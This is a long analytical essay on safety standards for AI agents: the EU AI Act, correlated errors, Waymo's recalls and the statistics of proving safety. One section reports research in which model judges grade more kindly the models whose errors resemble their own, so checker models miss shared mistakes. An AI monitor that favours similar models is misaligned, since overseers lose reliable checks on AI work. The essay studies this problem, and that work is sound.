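Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no minimum figure for accuracy. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance. An agent that settles claims for spoiled food isn't on the list, and cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own approval laws.

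The article does not set a human benchmark either. A developer of recruitment software does not have to show that the software is as accurate as a human recruiter, and cannot satisfy the article merely by showing that recruiters are worse. Another article, on risk management, requires developers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance and that suit the intended purpose. This is closer to an absolute risk limit, but developers choose the thresholds themselves. They could base them on human performance, and two companies selling similar software could choose different ones.

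These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Technical standards may define "appropriate" more precisely by then, and under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks.

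### Unknown failure rates

A limit of one in a billion is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Aircraft engineers combine the failure rates of parts instead of waiting for a billion hours of flying. If two independent pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. The FAA warns that data on parts are rarely precise and wants manufacturers to allow for this. It also treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A developer would have trouble showing this for two copies of one language model that check each other's work.

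Software was hard to fit into this scheme long before language models. The FAA accepts that complex systems may have too many possible states to test exhaustively. Developers may instead follow a strict process, checking that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction could do more harm. This is harder for a system that learns from data, because engineers do not write its rules one by one and cannot trace each decision back to a requirement. The safety case that UN rules require for self-driving cars is one way to assemble other evidence, but it does not supply the missing failure rate.

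A learned system's error rate also depends on the cases it handles. Suppose an insurer requires its claims agent to get no more than 2% of claims wrong. The agent gets 0.5% of ordinary claims wrong and 5.5% of unusual ones. In a normal year, 10% of claims are unusual, so its overall error rate is (0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 5.5%) = 1%, which is within the limit. After a flood, 40% of claims are unusual, and the same unchanged agent has an error rate of (0.6 × 0.5%) + (0.4 × 5.5%) = 2.5%, which is over the limit.

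A human comparison has an advantage here. Adjusters would also make more mistakes after a flood, so an insurer that gave some of the same claims to the agent and to adjusters could still tell which was better. With only a fixed limit, the insurer couldn't tell whether the work had become harder or the agent had become worse.

But this objection is much stronger for rare disasters than for common mistakes. The insurer can estimate a 2% error rate fairly well from a few thousand files, and it can repeat the check after a flood, so a fixed limit is quite practical for an agent like this. It is least practical for failures so rare and harmful that nobody can wait to count them, which are the failures supporters most want it to cover.

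### A limit can bar the safer system

Even when everyone knows the failure rates, a fixed limit can lead to more deaths, as can any standard stricter than human performance. In the country where human drivers kill 40 people per billion kilometres, the regulator might admit only self-driving cars that kill fewer than 10. It would then have to reject a car that kills 20, although replacing human drivers with that car would halve the deaths.

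Using aviation's number could make this much worse. At about one death per 100 million miles and an average speed of 30 miles an hour, American drivers cause roughly one death every 3.3 million hours of driving. A rule that allowed self-driving cars one fatal crash per billion hours would require them to be about 300 times safer. But the aviation limit applies to each failure condition separately. If a car had 100 ways to fail fatally and just met the limit on each, it would cause one fatal crash every 10 million hours and be only about three times safer than human drivers. A regulator that copied the number without deciding how to count failures would have little idea how strict its rule was.

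Supporters of fixed limits can answer that nobody should have to bear a very high risk just because the average person gains. HSE justifies its upper limits this way, as a matter of equity. This is a good reason for limiting the total danger to each person, but not for banning the car that kills 20, because the ban leaves pedestrians among human drivers who kill 40. The argument works better for an agent that adds a new danger, such as one that placed millions of trades no human would have placed, than for a robotaxi that replaces a more dangerous driver.

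A fixed limit can also be too loose. Suppose a construction company put an AI agent in charge of its cranes, and the workers' risk of death rose from 1 in 21,000 a year to 1 in 2,000. The risk would be about ten times as high but still within HSE's limit for workers. HSE would not accept this, because it expects companies to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates. The agent would therefore have to be about as safe as well-run building sites are now, which is again a comparison with people.

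## Whether shared errors make equal error rates unequal in harm

Accident rates and limits such as one failure per billion flight hours are averages, so they don't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. This matters for AI agents because sharing a model, software or data makes them prone to correlated errors, which tend to occur together.

Suppose two insurers each decide 10,000 claims a day and get 1% of them wrong over a year. The first employs human adjusters, who make mistakes for unrelated reasons, such as fatigue or a misread form, so the daily total stays close to 100. The second uses copies of a single agent that handles most claims well but misreads a new type of hail report, so it makes fewer than 100 mistakes on most days and thousands after a hailstorm. Both insurers meet the same acceptance threshold for annual error rate.

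### How correlation changes the spread

Let N be the number of decisions, p the error rate, and r the correlation between errors in any two decisions. If r is 0, knowing that one decision is wrong doesn't help anyone predict whether another is. If r is 1, all the decisions are right or wrong together. The number of errors then has:

average = Np

variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

A single decision has a variance of p(1 − p), so N unrelated decisions have a variance of Np(1 − p). Correlation adds r × p(1 − p) for each decision paired with each of the others. With 10,000 decisions, each is paired with 9,999 others, so even a tiny correlation can add more variance than the decisions have on their own. The table shows the result for an error rate of 1%. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical day's error count is from the average. The last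 column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of errors, so twice as many errors in a day do four times the harm.

| Correlation r | Average errors a day | Standard deviation | Average harm under the square rule (r = 0 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 | 10.8 |

Without correlation, there are between 80 and 120 errors on about 95% of days. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is three times the average. Since no day can have fewer than zero errors, a spread that large requires many days below the average and a few far above it. For example, an agent that makes about 68 errors a day on 99 days out of 100 and about 3,230 on the other day averages 100 errors a day and has a correlation of 0.1.

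Anyone who tested that agent on an ordinary day would find an error rate of 0.68% and conclude that it was better than the adjusters. Testing more claims on the same day would hardly help, because at r = 0.01, 10,000 decisions give about as much information on the average error rate as 99 unrelated decisions, and at r = 0.1 about as much as ten. The usual non-inferiority formula assumes unrelated decisions, so it would make such a test look far more conclusive than it is. Testers would learn more by spreading the same number of claims over many days and types of weather.

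### When bunched errors do more harm

If agents make an average of 100 errors a day and each error costs a policyholder $40, the average daily harm is $4,000, however correlated the errors are. People who object to agents because they tend to fail at the same time therefore have to show that harm grows faster than the number of errors.

Shared errors sometimes make equal error rates unequal in harm. Suppose the insurer's complaints staff can correct 200 wrong decisions a day before anyone is harmed. The human adjusters practically never make that many in a day, so their errors all get corrected in time. The agent's bad day leaves about 3,030 errors uncorrected, an average of 30 a day over the 100 days. Nearly all the lasting harm therefore comes from the agent, even though the error rates are equal.

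One large loss can also ruin a firm that would have survived many small ones. Knight Capital could probably have absorbed ten trading losses of $46 million in ten different years, but a single loss of $460 million nearly bankrupted it. Insurers worry about simultaneous losses for the same reason. Drivers can usually get around one stalled robotaxi, but 50 in the same district may block ambulances.

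But harm can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. If a street is already blocked, the tenth stalled car adds little to the delay. Errors that occur together are also easier to notice, and identical ones are easier to correct. An insurer that has misread 3,000 hail reports in the same way can reopen all those claims with one search, while 3,000 unrelated mistakes would have to be found one by one. In such cases, correlation between errors may reduce the total harm, so a regulator can't assume that shared errors always justify a stricter standard.

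### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model share its weaknesses. Two studies suggest that using models from several developers reduces this problem less than a company might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Stanford's public Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

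Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. An insurer that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be common to both models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé oddly, all the models will appear to err in the same direction.

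Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. They started from an existing measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

Two models with independent errors that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected overlap is 82%. If the observed overlap is 91%, then k = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, k equals the correlation r between their errors. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more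 capable.

A model is less effective at checking another model's work when the two make similar mistakes. Suppose an agent and its checker each get 2% of claims wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.04% of claims, so the checker misses one in 50 of the agent's errors. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, both are wrong on about 1% of claims, and the checker misses about half of the agent's errors.

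Goel and colleagues tested this kind of checking with nine models as judges and 39 as candidates. The judges marked written answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

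Given these studies, it is risky to assume that different models fail independently, but an insurer can't take the r for its own forecasts from them. They compare two models on the same question, whereas the variance formula uses the correlation between errors on different claims, which depends on how similar the claims are as well as on the models. People also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, and neither study measured how often. The closest comparison Kim and colleagues cite is Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents may be more or less alike.

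### One applicant and twenty employers

Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. An applicant whom one company wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this helps little if both companies use the same software to screen applicants.

In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a theoretical model of firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. They showed that each firm can gain by adopting a shared algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately than its own staff, but that the firms together may end up with worse hires than if none had adopted it. When two firms rank applicants separately, the second may notice a good applicant whom the first underrated, but if both use the same ranking, the second repeats the first one's mistake. In this model, an algorithm could meet a human-equivalent standard at every firm and still make hiring worse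 overall.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. If all the firms used the same model, it would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people.

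Applicants get an average of five interviews in each case. But a first interview matters more than a fifteenth, so the people shut out lose more than the others gain. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because all the firms offered the same job and some applicants may really have been unsuitable. Human recruiters would also agree with one another to some extent, and the simulation doesn't include any for comparison. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg, who argue that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those with several offers can choose among them.

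### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recalls are some of the best public evidence on shared errors outside the laboratory. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and can send them new software, so none has to be taken to a workshop.

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove around it while children were getting off. When NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October, it knew of only this incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others.

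Waymo described the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The feature and the change each had a sensible purpose, and the fault appeared only when they worked together. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

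Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October and sent a correction to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Before deciding on a recall in December, the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the notice doesn't give those rates.

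In a letter NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have received the correction. In one of the five, a Waymo drove past a school bus while a student was still in the road. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

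A violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American accident investigator, the Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

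On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, asking whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, and Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

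### Stalled cars, floods and closed lanes

Shared errors can also come from an event that affects many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at intersections. In April 2026, a system malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stuck in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

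Having too few remote workers can make such stoppages worse. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute. If ten requests arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If 800 cars request help at once because the traffic lights have gone out, the last one waits 40 minutes, with other traffic stuck behind it. This can happen even if the cars cross dark intersections at least as well as human drivers do, because the delay comes from so many cars requesting help at the same time.

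The flooded-road recall of May 2026 covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles and began with a single car. On 20 April, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo reacted the same day. It had not yet corrected the fault, so it protected the fleet by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

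Freeways were harder. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones, five of them on one day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven Waymos near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all had new software by 29 June.

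Eleven more Waymos drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, three of them on the last day. The next day, a Waymo on another freeway tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must show its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return.

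Waymo also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. It had allowed its cars on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company then filed two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, a problem that still had no permanent fix at the end of November. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand, which Waymo had fixed before filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents led to a collision or an injury.

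These faults are consistent with Waymo's good overall crash record. None of the recalls for school buses, floods or closed lanes followed a known injury, so the faults have added little or nothing to the number of people hurt so far. But they show that a fleet with a low crash rate can have a dangerous fault in every car. Such a fleet could still endanger a construction crew if several of its cars entered the crew's closed lane on one night.

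### Human errors also come together

Defenders of the human-equivalent standard can reply that people share errors too. If an insurer's training manual misstates one exclusion, every adjuster who learned from it may refuse the same valid claims. Drivers in one city may all treat a yellow light as a reason to speed up.

The Austin incident in January is a small example. Six vehicles passed the school bus, five of them with human drivers. Three of those five passed after the Waymo had stopped, another followed in the next lane, and the last passed from behind the Waymo after it had started moving again. The remote worker in Michigan also made an error. The investigators do not say why the human drivers drove on, but the six vehicles' errors were plainly not independent.

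The agent's error correlation should therefore be compared with the human one, rather than with zero. Suppose the correlation is 0.01 for an agent's errors and 0.005 for human errors. With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 100 for the agent and 71 for the humans. If human errors were uncorrelated, their standard deviation would be only 10. The gap between 100 and 71 is much smaller, and would hardly justify different thresholds.

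The correlation between human workers' errors is mostly unknown. It seems fairly low among insurance adjusters, since the audit in *Noise* found that they often set very different payouts for identical claims. This is unfair to the policyholders who get less, but it also means that many of the adjusters' errors differ. Copies of one agent would mostly give the same answer to the same claim, so they would treat policyholders more consistently, but when they made a mistake, they would harm all of them in the same way. Human practices also tend to vary between companies and cities, while a software release can reach every city in a few days.

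### One fault and one correction

A more promising reply, drawn from the earlier argument about corrections, is that a company has to find a shared fault only once and can then correct it everywhere.

The school bus record supports part of this reply. Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first incident it knew of, and the rollout took 12 days. No authority could have retrained 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But a company can install a correction in every car without knowing whether it has found every cause of the error. Waymo's update corrected one cause of illegal passing, and the cars kept passing buses illegally, in at least one case because a remote worker gave the wrong answer.

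The update may have helped even though most of the counted incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the federal query. If the cars passed 20 buses in the first two months and 30 in the following ten, most incidents would have come after the update, although the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three. Outsiders can't tell whether something like this happened unless NHTSA publishes dates and mileage.

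The absence of citations that Waymo reports is somewhat encouraging. Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, so at the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have seen about 30. Police do not cite every violation, but no citations at all would be surprising if the cars were behaving as before. If the problem is fixed, fixing it took about half a year from the first known incident and more than one correction.

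The closed-lane case is less encouraging, because the cars repeated the error months after the whole fleet had received an update meant to prevent it. The flood recall went better, at least at first, because Waymo restricted the whole fleet the day one car drove into the water. Companies can evidently instruct every car to avoid a situation much faster than they can get the cars to handle it.

Updating every copy at once can fix old faults, but it can also spread new ones, as the routine release behind the school bus problem did.

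### What a standard should require

A stricter error rate can offset the danger of shared errors, but it is inefficient. Under the square rule in the table, an agent whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 does 10.8 times as much harm on average as one whose errors are unrelated. To bring the harm back down through accuracy alone, the insurer would have to cut the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.1%. If it did so mainly by correcting common, unrelated mistakes, there would still be days when many errors occur together.

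Limiting how many decisions an agent makes between checks reduces the harm from its bad days. Suppose the insurer's staff check a sample of 50 decisions after every 1,000 claims. The sample would usually contain no errors on an ordinary day, but about 16 on a bad day, when the agent gets about 32% of claims wrong. The staff could then stop the agent after about 320 errors instead of 3,230, even though it is no more accurate. This works because shared errors are easy to notice, but only if someone checks and, unlike Knight's staff, has the power to stop the system.

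Staged updates apply the same idea to new software. A company installs a release on a tenth of its cars, watches them, and then updates the rest. But rare faults may not show up in time. If a fully updated fleet passes 1.5 school buses a week in one city, a tenth of the fleet would pass one about every seven weeks. Waymo took several weeks to install its August 2025 release on most of its cars, and did not find the fault until later. Staging is better at catching a fault that occurs daily than one that depends on an unusual street or a particular time of year. Engineers can partly compensate by testing each release in simulation on known hazards, such as buses and cones, before any car receives it.

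Using varied systems also helps, but how much depends on how different they really are. If the insurer divided its 10,000 claims equally among ten agents with unrelated errors, the standard deviation would fall from 315 to 100. If errors by different agents were half as correlated as errors by the same agent, it would fall only to about 234. Kim and Goel's findings suggest that an insurer shouldn't count on the drop to 100, even if it buys from ten companies. Ten agents also take more work to test than one, and some will probably be less accurate than the best. For hiring, where one flawed ranking could shut a person out of a whole industry, variety may be worth these drawbacks.

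A regulator can respond to a shared fault without tightening every standard, as California did with its freeway ban. The state withdrew permission for the roads where the cars had repeated one error, but still let them drive on city streets. A stricter limit on crashes would not have led to the ban, because the closed-lane incidents involved no crashes.

These measures help less when each error does its full harm at once, as when a car hits a pedestrian. The average error rate matters most for that kind of harm, and the case for requiring agents to outperform humans needs a reason other than correlated errors.

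## Whether equality with humans can be measured before and after release

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can run self-driving cars for years without learning whether they kill fewer people than human drivers would. Mistakes in office work are much more common, but a fair comparison with a human is harder to define.

### How much failure-free driving is enough

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in each mile, and the miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95% confident that its cars are safer than p, a company must drive so far that cars with a rate of p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

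e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an insurer needs about 3,000 files without a ruinous mistake to show that its claims agent makes one in fewer than one file in 1,000. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show that its cars do no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company needs 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

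Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, because they would cause three deaths on average over that distance. Cars ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time. After one death, the company could still pass by reaching 435 million miles without a second. A regulator that requires this proof of equality will therefore mostly approve cars that are much safer than human drivers.

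A tenfold improvement, which Families for Safe Streets wants, is much harder to prove for deaths. The limit falls to 0.109 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death to pass. Cars exactly ten times as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and nearly always fail. Cars 20 times as safe would have only a 22% chance of passing. To raise that chance to about 80%, a regulator would have to extend the test to roughly 17 billion miles and allow up to 11 deaths. Human drivers would cause about 180 deaths over the same distance.

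Before release, companies cannot drive self-driving cars far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, which is one reason Britain refused to set a numerical target. But if human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, a company can show convincingly within a few million miles that its cars have fewer.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024).

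If the human figures are right, the gap is too large to be due to chance, so the cars are safer than average drivers on both measures. It is less certain that they are ten times safer. Cars exactly ten times as safe would average 5.8 serious crashes over this distance, and would have three or fewer about 17% of the time. Waymo's cars are well short of a tenfold improvement for crashes with any injury.

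Waymo's fleet has driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its figures for serious crashes include fatal ones.

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with self-driving cars. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the places where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashes in both groups regardless of fault.

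NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo allows for this by raising the human rate for injury crashes, which means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, the estimated share that is reported. The correction favours Waymo, but without it the cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so if police also miss some of those, the cars' advantage is larger than the published figure.

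The unit of comparison can also mislead. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both humans and its own cars.

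Crash risk also varies within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. The table shows the resulting comparison for crashes with any injury.

| Area | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
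| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |

Most of the difference between San Francisco and Los Angeles comes from the human crash rate, which is almost three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly similar. The San Francisco cars would show a reduction of 73% instead of 90% if they were compared with Los Angeles drivers. San Francisco's streets may be harder to drive, or its police may record a larger share of crashes. Either way, a company can improve its percentage by expanding into a city where the human rate is higher, without making its cars safer.

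### What the record leaves out

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver in an area, whereas British and UN rules refer to a careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. In the earlier invented example, the average driver crashed 1.45 times as often as a careful one. At that ratio, an 82% reduction against the average driver would be a 74% reduction against the careful one. Waymo's cars would probably still have an advantage over careful drivers.

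Waymo does use a more demanding standard of comparison in simulations, a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. In one study it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the people involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company can run such a study before release, but it covers only crashes that humans have had, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one might still do very well in it.

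The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it gave California no direct evidence about the roads it banned the cars from in November. The five areas get little snow, so neither the cars nor the human drivers were tested in it. The cars could also get help from remote workers, so the record reflects the performance of both. A company with different software or fewer remote workers can't use that record as evidence about its own cars.

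Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. By the rule of three, zero injury claims over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 per million miles. A second study covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property claims.

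Some of that advantage might have come from Waymo's newer vehicles, since newer cars tend to have better safety equipment. Swiss Re therefore also compared Waymo with people driving models from 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were still 90% for injuries and 86% for property damage. These results make it unlikely that gaps in police records explain Waymo's advantage. However, Waymo took part in the study, which compares its cars with ordinary drivers rather than careful ones.

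### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo adds up the miles from all its software versions. This is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but less useful for deciding whether next month's version is safe, because that version has not driven any of those miles. For example, Waymo's record up to August 2025 could not have revealed the school bus fault that a release introduced that month.

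A regulator could restart the count at each update, but would then rarely have enough evidence. Suppose a fleet drives 12 million miles between updates. Human drivers would have about 45 injury crashes and 2.5 serious ones over that distance at the rates in Waymo's comparison, and 0.13 deaths at the national rate. A version with Waymo's usual record would have about eight injury crashes, a clear improvement. But a version no safer than humans would still have no serious crashes about 8% of the time, and the death count would provide almost no evidence.

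Ignoring all the earlier miles is too strict, though, since most of the software usually stays the same. A regulator might instead count old miles at a discount. Suppose, for illustration, that each update reduced the value of all earlier evidence by a tenth. A fleet driving 12 million miles per version could then never accumulate the equivalent of more than 120 million miles (12 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.81 × 12 + ... = 12 ÷ 0.1), so it would never reach 275 million. The right discount depends on what changed. A new map of one street should require almost no discount, while a new method of predicting what other road users will do might justify starting again.

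Updates matter less for office agents whose errors are common, because a new version can be tested quickly. An insurer, for example, can run it on several thousand closed claims within hours, at little cost. But if the insurer's engineers keep adjusting the agent until it does well on those claims, its results on them gradually become a poor guide to how it handles new claims. The insurer would need to keep some claims hidden from the engineers and replace them regularly.

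### Comparing finished work

Office work has no equivalent of a crash record, so researchers mostly give people and AI systems the same tasks. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced one such test, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that version with a model's, without knowing which was which.

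In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A score above 50% does not by itself mean that a model has overtaken the professionals, because ties count in its favour. If two equally good workers tie in a share t of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, so each is "as good or better" in:

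(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

With ties in 20% of comparisons, two equally good workers would each score 60%. A score of 83% is above equality unless ties are very common, so recent models probably beat experienced professionals on the typical GDPval task. But the score doesn't show how bad the other 17% are. A legal brief that a judge finds slightly less clear counts the same as one that cites the wrong law, although only the second would lose the case.

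### METR's human testers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

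A 50% success rate is far below what an employer would accept, and METR's method can't easily be used to measure higher reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon for 99% success would require many more tasks. METR's data contained 228 tasks when Fithian (2026) reanalysed it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. By the rule of three, even if a model had completed all 228, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such tasks was below about 1.3%, which is not enough to establish 99% success.

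Repeating the tasks would not solve this. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task it always completes adds almost no information about the tasks it can't do. An employer also can't assume that an agent with a 50% success rate will complete a task on the second try after failing the first.

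The human times in METR's comparison are also uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the November update are also estimates. The "27 hours" figure therefore depends partly on judgments about how long people would need for long tasks.

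Some errors in the human times make models look better and others make them look worse. METR's testers come to each task without knowing the project, as a new freelancer would. A regular employee would probably be faster, so METR's times, and therefore the models' time horizons, are probably too long. But METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's figures are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a model equals a particular worker.

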